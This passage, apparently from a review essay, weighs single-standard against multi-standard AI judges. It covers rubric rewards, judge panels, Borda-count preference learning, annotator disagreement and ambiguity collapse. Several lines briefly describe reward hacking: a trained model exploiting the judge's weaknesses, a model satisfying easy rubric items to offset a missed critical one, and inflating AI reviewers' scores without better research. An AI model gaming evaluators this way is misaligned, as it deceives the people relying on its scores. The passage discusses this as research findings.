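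How far perspectivism applies depends on the criterion. Many of the reviewed datasets measure persuasiveness, which varies with the audience. If liberals find an editorial convincing and conservatives don't, both can be right about its effect on them. Whether premise 1 contains an "ought" doesn't depend on who is reading it. Keeping Claude Opus 4's rating of 0.9 as a perspective would preserve a mistake. But deciding the freedom critique by majority vote would discard a view that its holder kept after hours of discussion.

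### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) uses the expert ratings to improve a judge. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers average the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They trained it to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating instead of the exact number, so a near miss is penalised only slightly. They measure error as the share of pairs of critiques that the judge ranks in the wrong order, weighted by the gap between the expert's scores.

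Training reduced the error on all five train-test splits and closed about half of the gap between the original model and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training lowered it to 0.053.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Among critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the AI-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The trained model gave none of them such a high score. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, which suggests that the model had not just learned to distrust the way AI models write. Results for Mandarin translations were less consistent. Hardly anyone would defend the critiques the model learned to reject, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it handles a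 case like the freedom critique, on which good raters differ. The researchers also expect that a model trained to get high scores from this judge would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a model's score on the dataset as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. A score of 100 would mean that the model reproduced the human ratings perfectly, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 because those ratings are noisy. A model that scored far above 85 would probably have learned the raters' quirks as well as their reasons. The dataset makes up 60% of a wider index of conceptual reasoning, on which Claude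 Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases in which experts had clear preferences among research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, four for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair.

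| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

When the researchers counted every preference, agreement fell from 53% before the discussion to 49% after it. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose only among preferences that people held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two discussion partners' first scores gave 57%, so Baig and colleagues conclude that talking added something that averaging did not. That is plausible, but they had only 70 strong-confidence comparisons before the discussion and 58 after it, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the rise.

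They then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement to 83% but left just 18 comparisons. To get more, they also compared proposals written for different questions, which produced 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores agreed with its labels 77% of the time. This estimate would have been between 70% and 82% if they had dropped different pairs at the last step. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

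Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, the most of the 19 models in the August 2026 results. Claude Opus 5, which led the index of conceptual reasoning that month, matched 51%. Evidently, a model can be good at judging arguments without being good at predicting which project these researchers would prefer.

### What the filter removed

Baig and colleagues started with 328 comparisons between proposals for the same question and kept the 58 judged with strong confidence after discussion. If the rest contained only mistakes, the filter improved the data, but if people had applied different standards, it removed the cases where a multi-standard judge would be most useful. The recorded discussions offer some evidence of which happened. A language model summarised 129 disagreements and assigned each a main cause.

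| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, missing knowledge and confusing text account for 32% of the disagreements, and better information or clearer writing could remove these. Another 21% come from different standards, like those Kuhn described among scientists who share criteria but weigh them differently. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step, while a colleague thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reason, but they kept their original rankings.

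The largest group fits neither description. Two researchers who expect different results from an experiment disagree about a fact, and running the experiment might show who was right. Until then, a judge could report that one proposal is better if the technique generalises and the other is better if it doesn't. This would help a funder more than a single preference would, without requiring a choice between values.

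These shares cover disagreements raised in discussion, including some that the researchers resolved, so the mix among the discarded comparisons could be different. The filter may well remove differences of standard more often than mistakes. A researcher who sees a close trade-off between novelty and tractability is likely to report medium confidence or give both proposals similar scores, and either would exclude the pair. A researcher who has misread a proposal may be very confident. Having the same people rate the discarded pairs again some weeks later would help distinguish the two, because preferences that reflect a standard should persist more often than those that came from inattention.

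The filter didn't remove every dispute either. In 16 of the 92 final pairs, the comparisons with other researchers' scores mostly went against the label, so a model loses credit on these pairs for agreeing with those researchers.

Some of the models' errors also look like differences in priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' answers about novelty correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but at only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own preferences. Their answers about importance correlated at 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences and at 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' own. The models apparently recognised the novelty that the researchers valued but gave it little weight. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' judge models often agreed about the qualities of two responses but chose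 different winners.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite the rubric's instruction to raters not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised five models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points.

### Journal rankings as the standard

A designer can avoid choosing among experts by using decisions that a whole field has already made. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published articles to short pitches that gave only the research question and theoretical framing. They treated the prestige of the journal that had published each article, on a four-tier scale, as the correct answer for its pitch.

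In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members placed 36.2% of the pitches in the right tier on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, not counting ties, and the majority vote of 174 junior researchers was right 40.8% of the time. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%. A small model trained on 4,479 other pitches placed 59.2% correctly.

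The editors' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.047). Krippendorff's alpha, which here counted near misses as partial agreement, was 0.307. Gong and colleagues conclude that the editors roughly agreed on which pitches were better but put the boundaries between tiers in different places.

The AI models had a similar problem. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. Yet when three leading models had to pick the better of two pitches, they chose the one from the higher tier 74% to 79% of the time. So a judge that seems very poor at assigning grades can still be good at ranking.

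The trained model's success doesn't show that it judges ideas better than the editors do. Journals accept finished papers, and the pitches left out methods and results. An editor who calls a pitch "fair" may be right even if excellent data later got the paper into a top journal. Gong and colleagues accept that a journal's tier is only a proxy for quality. Their model has learned how one field's journals sort ideas, which changes over time. A version trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent pitches, while the same type of model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The older version assigned the top tier about 50% too often, which the researchers attribute to rising competition for places in journals.

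### Separate ratings for separate qualities

The largest of these studies, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had language models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, then invited the preprints' authors to assess them. The scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

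Bao and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how much each quality counted toward willingness to pursue a hypothesis. In their regression, probability had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Probability counted for more in biology and medicine than in the social sciences. The researchers suggest that failed experiments cost more in the life sciences, which would make the extra caution reasonable.

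Three general-purpose judge models, all from 2025 or earlier, did poorly when they rated the hypotheses with the scientists' own rubric. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61% agreement they found between reviewers of conference papers. Those reviewers were assessing whole papers, so the comparison doesn't establish that the model agrees with scientists better than another scientist would. The experiment does show that the qualities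 are distinct, because a model trained only on novelty did no better than chance at predicting feasibility (41% to 49% accuracy).

Separate ratings also help to locate bias. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI-generated hypotheses, but they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. They may have had less time, or they may have been reluctant to use ideas from AI, since all the participants knew where the hypotheses came from. A judge trained only on willingness to pursue would learn to treat this lower willingness as evidence that the ideas were worse.

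## The case for one standard

Separate ratings tell a funder more than a single score does, but the funder still has to decide which proposals to pay for. The argument for a single-standard judge has five premises:

1. A judge should treat like cases alike.
2. Decisions such as acceptance or ranking need one ordering of the candidates.
3. Much disagreement is noise, and pooling verdicts removes it.
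4. If several standards are available, the people being judged will pick the one that favours them.
5. Training a model requires one reward.

The premises are largely independent, so the case for one standard could hold for a conference that has to select papers but not for a tutor who comments on drafts.

### Like cases and single decisions

German law exams show how unfair it can be to let each examiner set the standard. *GPBam* cites research in which many examiners regraded the same answers, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. The gap between extremes grows with the number of examiners, but it was also large in *BenGER*, where a small group of blind reviewers gave the same solution marks that differed by as much as 23.9 points out of 100 on average. A student's grade, like a defendant's sentence, should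 not depend on who judges the case, even if each examiner can defend their mark.

This is an argument for consistency, which doesn't require a single standard. A judge that applies the same three standards to every exam answer is as consistent as a judge that applies one. But if each examiner may choose which of the three verdicts to follow, two identical answers can get different grades. The first premise counts against letting each reader choose among the verdicts, but not against reporting several verdicts and combining them in the same way every time.

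The second premise is strongest when places are limited. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) accepted 660 of 2,540 submissions in 2017. If papers A and B had been competing for the last place, the organisers could not have chosen between them knowing only that A was better by one standard and B by another.

They could, however, have applied a declared rule to several verdicts. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes such a system for checking whether AI models comply with regulations. Each criterion has a weight and a minimum score, and a model that misses any minimum fails, whatever its weighted total. If the judges' scores differ by more than a set amount, a person decides. A conference could similarly accept papers that pass under every standard, reject those that pass under none, and discuss the rest.

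A defender of one standard can reply that such a rule is itself a standard with more parts, which is largely true, since it also contains weights and thresholds. But the rule keeps the separate verdicts on record, so authors can see which standard their paper failed, and the organisers can change the rule without judging every paper again. The drawback is that somebody has to deal with the disputed cases, many of which may be disputed only because a judge made a mistake. In Dussert's tests on 49 annotated cases, four small models agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Dussert left for future work whether disagreement between judges identifies the cases that need a person.

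### Pooling verdicts

Pooling judges' verdicts can make the result more accurate because their independent mistakes partly cancel out. A majority vote suits categories such as "correct" and "incorrect", while a mean or median suits scores. If three judges give a paper 7, 7 and 1, the mean is 5 and the median is 7. The median is better if the third judge malfunctioned, but worse if that judge was the only one to notice that the data were invented. *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that averaging is the best method only when judges' errors are centred on the truth and very large errors are rare, and argues that the errors of real judge models don't meet these conditions.

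In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested a panel of three small models from different developers against GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. The panel decided by majority vote whether answers to factual questions were correct. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763 on the first dataset, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, 0.906 against 0.841 on the second, and 0.867 against 0.830 on the third. The panel also cost about an eighth as much. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset to 0.725, so part of its deficit came from the prompt.

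Later results are mixed. *GradeLegal* (2026) compared models' grades for German law exams with experts' grades. *GPBam* reports that pooling three models in that study raised agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, by up to 0.15 over the best of the three.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much less benefit from a panel on three sets of questions about everyday inferences, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best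 member 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a designer may not know in advance which model is best, so a panel can still be safer than a model chosen at random.

These questions don't all have one right answer. If 60 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 a third, a judge that picks the second label is wrong by Kohli's measure but agrees with 30 people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore compared how 32 models split on each item with how people split. The models' split was about as close to the human one as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people would have been. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two strong members with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points and made the members' errors more varied.

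Defenders of pooling can accept that some disagreement is reasonable and still want to remove the rest by pooling judges who apply the same standard. A designer could average three judges who favour rigour and, separately, three who favour originality. This would reduce the noise in each verdict but still leave two verdicts. Averaging all six together would also remove the difference between the standards, as Baig and colleagues' filter may have done when it discarded comparisons on which researchers lacked confidence.

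### Learning one rule for a whole community

Pooling overall scores still lets each reviewer weigh the criteria differently. A few reviewers may reject a highly novel paper because it has too few experiments, although most of the field would have welcomed it. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) proposes learning the community's rule for turning scores on each criterion into a recommendation.

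The organisers of the AAAI 2013 conference tried to write such a rule by hand. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. A clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect could meet this condition. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

The learned rule works as follows:

1. Each reviewer scores papers on several criteria and gives an overall recommendation.
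2. An algorithm considers every rule under which higher criterion scores never lower the recommendation.
3. It picks the rule whose recommendations are closest to those the reviewers gave.
4. It applies this rule to the criterion scores in each review, and the result replaces the reviewer's own recommendation.

The third step needs a definition of "closest". Noothigattu and colleagues consider a family of measures with two settings, p and q, which control how heavily large differences count within one reviewer's reviews and across reviewers. They choose between the measures by asking which satisfy three axioms:

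- **Consensus.** If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, so does the rule.
- **Efficiency.** If one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's at every position, the rule gives it at least as high a recommendation.
- **Strategyproofness.** Reviewers can't bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting them.

They prove that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. This setting adds up the absolute differences between the rule's recommendations and the reviewers'. If the reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores, the rule gives it the median of their recommendations, or the lower of the two middle ones if there are two. Suppose one reviewer thinks a paper deserves 1 and another thinks it deserves 0. Under a rule that used the mean, the first could report 2 and raise the result from 0.5 to the 1 she wanted. The lower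 median stays at 0 for any score she reports above 0.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017. The learned rule selected 79.2% of the papers the conference had accepted, so it would have replaced about 135 of the 649 accepted papers in the data. They believe the new selection is better because it represents the community's opinion. But peer review has no independent measure of quality against which to test this, and a majority's weights can be as questionable as one reviewer's.

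The axioms also leave out some reasonable demands. In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) compare a paper whose recommendations are 8, 8, 3 and 8 with one whose recommendations are 8, 8, 9 and 8. The median is 8 for both, although the second paper did as well or better with every reviewer. They prove that a method whose results change smoothly with the data can't satisfy consensus, always reward such an improvement and be strategyproof at the same time.

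The more damaging objection is that the original proof assumes reviewers agree on every criterion score. When reviewers disagree, as they usually do, the method violates all three axioms as originally stated. A tiny change in one paper's criterion scores can also cause a large jump in the rating of an unrelated paper.

The learned rule is easier to defend as a diagnostic tool, because it then doesn't have to replace anyone's recommendation. According to Barceló and colleagues, the organisers of AAAI 2022 used it to find reviews whose overall recommendations didn't fit their criterion scores in the usual way. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) measures subjectivity by the distance between evaluators' overall scores and a learned rule. Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest learning separate rules for groups such as theoretical and applied researchers, which could show where a community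 has several standards. They had no efficient algorithm for finding the groups, however.

### Choosing the favourable standard

Authors and companies, like reviewers, have a reason to manipulate a verdict. Suppose three standards each accept 30% of papers, and authors need to satisfy only one. If the verdicts were independent, 65.7% of papers would pass (1 − 0.7³). Real verdicts are usually correlated, which would lower this figure, but adding a standard could never reduce the number of papers that pass. Similarly, a company could advertise whichever standard ranked its model first.

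The danger comes from letting the person being judged choose which standard counts. If a conference announced in advance that papers must satisfy all three standards, only 0.3³ = 2.7% would pass under the same assumptions. A single standard can be exploited too, since authors can raise AI reviewers' scores by rewriting a paper without improving the research. Defenders of one standard can still object that, even under a fixed rule, a rejected author could quote the one favourable verdict in an appeal. That is a real drawback, although an editor who has all three verdicts can see what the author left out.

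### From a rubric to a training reward

Training leaves no time to discuss disputed cases, because the algorithm needs a numerical reward for every answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science. The model labels each item, and the researchers weighted the labels "essential" at 1.0, "important" at 0.7, "optional" at 0.3 and "pitfall" at 0.9. The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns, as in the training method for audio reasoning. An answer earns the weight of a pitfall item by avoiding the mistake it describes.

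Suppose a medical question has two essential items, one important item and one optional item, with a total weight of 3.0. An answer that leaves out an essential warning but satisfies everything else gets 2.0/3.0 = 0.67, the same score as an answer that contains only the two essential items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model can learn to make up for a missed critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

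Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. On a set of HealthBench questions, which test medical advice, a model trained this way scored 35.9%. Training with ratings based on a reference answer gave 31.7%, and ratings based on neither a rubric nor a reference gave 23.9%. HealthBench uses doctors' rubrics for grading, which may favour models trained on rubrics. The method was also less transparent, because the judge combined the criteria using weights nobody had specified.

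Even explicit weights may not have the intended effect if a judge spreads its scores more widely on one criterion than on another. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied this in judges that give each criterion a continuous score reflecting their confidence that an answer satisfies it. Rescaling the scores so that satisfying any criterion raised its score by the same amount on average reduced the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26%, partly because stretching a criterion's small differences also enlarges its random errors. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute worked better.

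Some methods build the rubric to fit a preference people have already expressed. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates criteria that explain why one answer was preferred to another, and keeps only the rubrics that lead a judge to the same preference. The researchers also found that removing a few criteria from existing rubrics changed accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points, and concluded that many criteria are redundant. That may be right, but a test against a single preferred answer can't show whether the removed criteria mattered to people who preferred the other one.

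Each answer does need one number in a given training run, as in the fifth premise, but that number doesn't have to come from one standard. A developer could score each answer by three standards and use the lowest score, or train separate models for users with different aims. Separate models cost more, and someone still has to choose the lowest-score rule. If the developer doesn't choose a rule, the training method will still combine people's preferences in some way.

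### The Borda count in preference learning

Many reward models learn from people's choices between two answers. Developers fit a score to each answer so that a larger gap between two scores means people are more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when people choose for different reasons and the data don't record those reasons.

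With enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores provably rank the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option, averaged over the other options. It gives the same order as the voting rule that awards points for rank.

Suppose 100 people compare three abstracts for the same paper. One is plain and accurate, one is lively but exaggerates the results, and one is absurdly exaggerated. Sixty want accuracy and would accept only the plain abstract. They rank the plain one first, the lively one second and the absurd one last. The other 40 want excitement and rank the lively one first, the absurd one second and the plain one last.

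| | Preferred to plain | Preferred to lively | Preferred to absurd | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lively | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Absurd | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score the lively abstract highest, although 60 of the 100 people find it unacceptable and prefer the plain one. The lively abstract wins because everyone prefers it to the absurd one. Without the absurd abstract, the plain one would win by 60 to 40. This dependence on a third option violates one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

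The Borda count can also fail a minority that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information makes each of 80 richer students worse off by 1 unit and each of 20 poorer students better off by 10. The net gain is 20 × 10 − 80 × 1 = 120 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out. No method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because they don't record how much each person cares.

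Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by average benefit if the unrecorded factors add the same kind of random variation to every option. Pooling therefore works well when disagreement is only noise of this kind. When people have different aims, some may also have reason to misreport their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count.

They propose fitting a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which people had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average scores, but for only 13.4% when it ranked them by the low end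 of each range. Either way, it recognised the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66.2% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary model's 68.2%. The improvement in safety came from using a cautious rule to turn each range back into one number, since recording the disagreement was not enough by itself.

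## The case for showing several standards

A majority vote, a median and a learned rule all remove disagreement to reach a verdict. People who want judges to show several standards believe that disagreement between careful people is information that whoever acts on the verdict may need. Researchers who collect labels for training AI argued this years before language models were used as judges.

### Disagreement in labelled data

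In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had online workers and medical experts read sentences and choose the relation that each one expressed between two marked terms. All the workers chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that said people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, because otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, but the sentence does not state it.

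Combining votes into a single label hides how clear a sentence is. In one batch, one sentence got 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else. Another sentence got four votes for "other", three for "no relation", two each for "cause" and "symptom", and one for "associated with". Taking the most popular answer would label the first sentence "symptom" and the second "other", and the two labels would look equally certain.

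Managers of labelling projects often respond to disagreement by writing longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this raised agreement but not quality. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going elsewhere to escape the chaos in Washington counted as placing her in Washington. Experts didn't solve the problem either. They agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and their overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 81% for the online workers.

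Aroyo and Welty's results don't require their conclusion that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. The wartime sentence is unclear, and an annotator who insisted that it plainly states a treatment would be wrong. Aroyo and Welty also treat some people as wrong, since their method flags workers who keep disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone else. That should catch people who click at random, but it could also catch a lone specialist with a better reading.

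Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates plausible differences between annotators' labels from errors such as lapses of attention. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they're just mad at their agent, readers can reasonably take this as a yes or a no. Plank cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels. The evidence shows that disagreement often carries information, but Plank describes telling useful disagreement from error as an open problem.

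Developers still discard disagreement. In a review of research published between 2020 and 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) describe a "consensus trap" in which developers treat disagreement as technical noise.

### Ambiguity collapse

Keeping every vote shows that people understand a term differently, but a judge that applies the term still has to interpret it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model settling on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide its meaning. The concept also covers vague terms, which have a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. In 2023, after a new law prohibited library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find them. A plain yes or no would hide the fact that the Bible is a borderline case.

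They sort the risks into three levels. Process-level risks concern what people stop doing. A hiring committee that has to work out what "qualified" means may learn something about the job, and others can ask its members to defend their answer. If a model supplies a shortlist, the committee may skip that discussion, and the power to define "qualified" passes to the model's developers. Students who let a model interpret a novel lose practice at interpreting.

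At the output level, the user doesn't see the other interpretations or learn that a case was borderline. The model may also replace the user's values with its own while appearing to report a fact, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call normative smuggling. A manager who cares most about teamwork could receive a list of candidates ranked by productivity and take it for an objective ranking.

Some risks arise from many people relying on models. If later researchers reuse a model's labels as data, its interpretation can become the default. Models from different companies may converge on the same interpretation, or they may give different groups different interpretations of a word such as "equality", causing people to misunderstand one another. People may also become less willing to leave a question open.

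Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual, and the evidence for these risks is uneven. They cite studies in which students who used language models made less effort and gave weaker justifications, but an editor reading a verdict is in a different position from a student learning to write. On the risk that one interpretation will spread, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that newer models' outputs were more diverse than older ones' but still less diverse than web search results. The unusually similar criticisms in AI reviews of scientific papers are also evidence of this risk. The claim that society will lose its tolerance for ambiguity depends mostly on analogies, such as the weaker spatial memory of people who rely heavily on GPS.

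### A rubric for political bias

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main example of an automated judge is one that OpenAI built to measure political bias in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions, and had a version of GPT-5 grade the answers. The grader scores five kinds of bias:

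- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist
- refusing to answer without a "valid justification"

It then gives one final score from 0 to 1.

People with different politics disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, so the grader has to take a political position to measure political bias. One of OpenAI's questions asks for the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico. Suppose ChatGPT lists only costs. One grader could find that it answered the question, and another that it accepted the question's slant by leaving out the benefits. The rubric allows one-sided answers when the user requests them, but the two graders would disagree about whether this user did.

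OpenAI discloses more of its standard than many designers do. It defines each kind of bias, reports how models differ across them, and ties "valid justification" to a published document about how its models should behave. Defining a term helps when people use it in different senses, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle borderline cases. Even the answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, though the grader may also have applied the terms differently from the people who wrote the answers. OpenAI's finding that its newer models show about 30% less bias therefore depends on what the grader counts as bias.

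In the experiment with Anthropic's written principles, the judge models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of the scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that agreement might have been more troubling, because it would have made one interpretation look like the only correct one. But if agreement and disagreement both fit their theory, neither is good evidence for it. The theory depends on the prior argument that the phrase has several legitimate interpretations. That argument is persuasive for "humanity's benefit" but would be much less persuasive for "contains an arithmetic error".

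Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to a model choosing one interpretation only when the choice causes one of the harms they list. Showing several standards could also cause some of those harms. They note that vague language can hold a coalition together, as when protesters with different grievances share a slogan. A department might agree to hire for "excellence" until a judge showed its members that half of them meant teaching and half meant research. Revealing this disagreement might lead to a better decision, but it could also end a compromise that had worked for years.

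### Unjustified suppression of disagreement

Disagreement can disappear long before an automated judge gives a verdict. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) defines perspectival homogenization as the unjustified exclusion or weakening of relevant disagreement in some part of an AI system's design, evaluation or alignment. A majority vote excludes the minority's view, and an average weakens it. Choosing all the raters from one group or publishing only pooled labels can have the same effect. A single system can have this problem even if every other system is different.

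Suppose two of ten raters recognise a coded insult because they have spent years campaigning against that kind of abuse. A majority vote labels the post harmless, and a system trained on that label will miss similar posts. The system is less accurate, and its errors harm the people those posts attack. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this kind of problem both epistemic and ethical. They cite research in which models were more likely to label African American English as toxic and failed to recognise homophobic posts as hateful.

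They give four reasons to expect disagreement to improve knowledge. People with different backgrounds bring different skills and information. Members of a mistreated group who have worked together against the mistreatment may be better at recognising it. Opponents press each other for reasons and look for evidence that the other side has missed. And if informed people disagree, that is itself a reason to be less confident.

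These reasons also apply to questions with right answers. For example, only one evaluator may see that an AI model's output threatens someone's privacy, because she knows of another dataset that could identify the person. A vote would treat her judgment as an outlier.

Fazelpour and Fleisher cite some empirical research, including findings that groups whose members disagree do better on a logic puzzle. But most of the benefits they describe come from people talking to each other, and they warn that collecting isolated judgements doesn't produce these benefits. This weakens the argument as a case for a multi-standard judge, because an editor who reads three verdicts hasn't taken part in a discussion. The fourth reason still applies, since an editor who sees conflicting verdicts has reason not to be too sure. If the judge also gives the best reasons for each verdict, the editor gets some of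 the benefit of an argument between opponents.

They advise looking for people with relevant knowledge rather than preserving every minority view, and not assuming that someone has that knowledge just because of their demographic group. They also want evaluators to collect reasons along with verdicts. A view that lacks evidence or rests on a fallacy should count for less, and a conclusion reached by independent and reliable routes should count for more. For papers A and B, one evaluator might favour rigour because recent results in the field had failed to replicate, while another might favour A because its authors work at a famous university. A vote would count these two preferences equally, but someone who knew the reasons could discount the second.

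The definition covers only unjustified suppression, so a judge that applies one standard isn't necessarily at fault. A conference with one place left, for example, has a justification for reducing several views to one decision. Under Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument, the conference must state that justification and record what it left out, but it doesn't have to show several verdicts.

### Value capture

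A public score can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. In the definition that Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives, it happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out.
2. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number.
3. The simplified version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions.

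Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Before the ranking, applicants visited schools, read about their missions and asked themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate careers or on serving poor communities nearby. The ranking gave most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment, so a school that spent its money on community work fell in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions.

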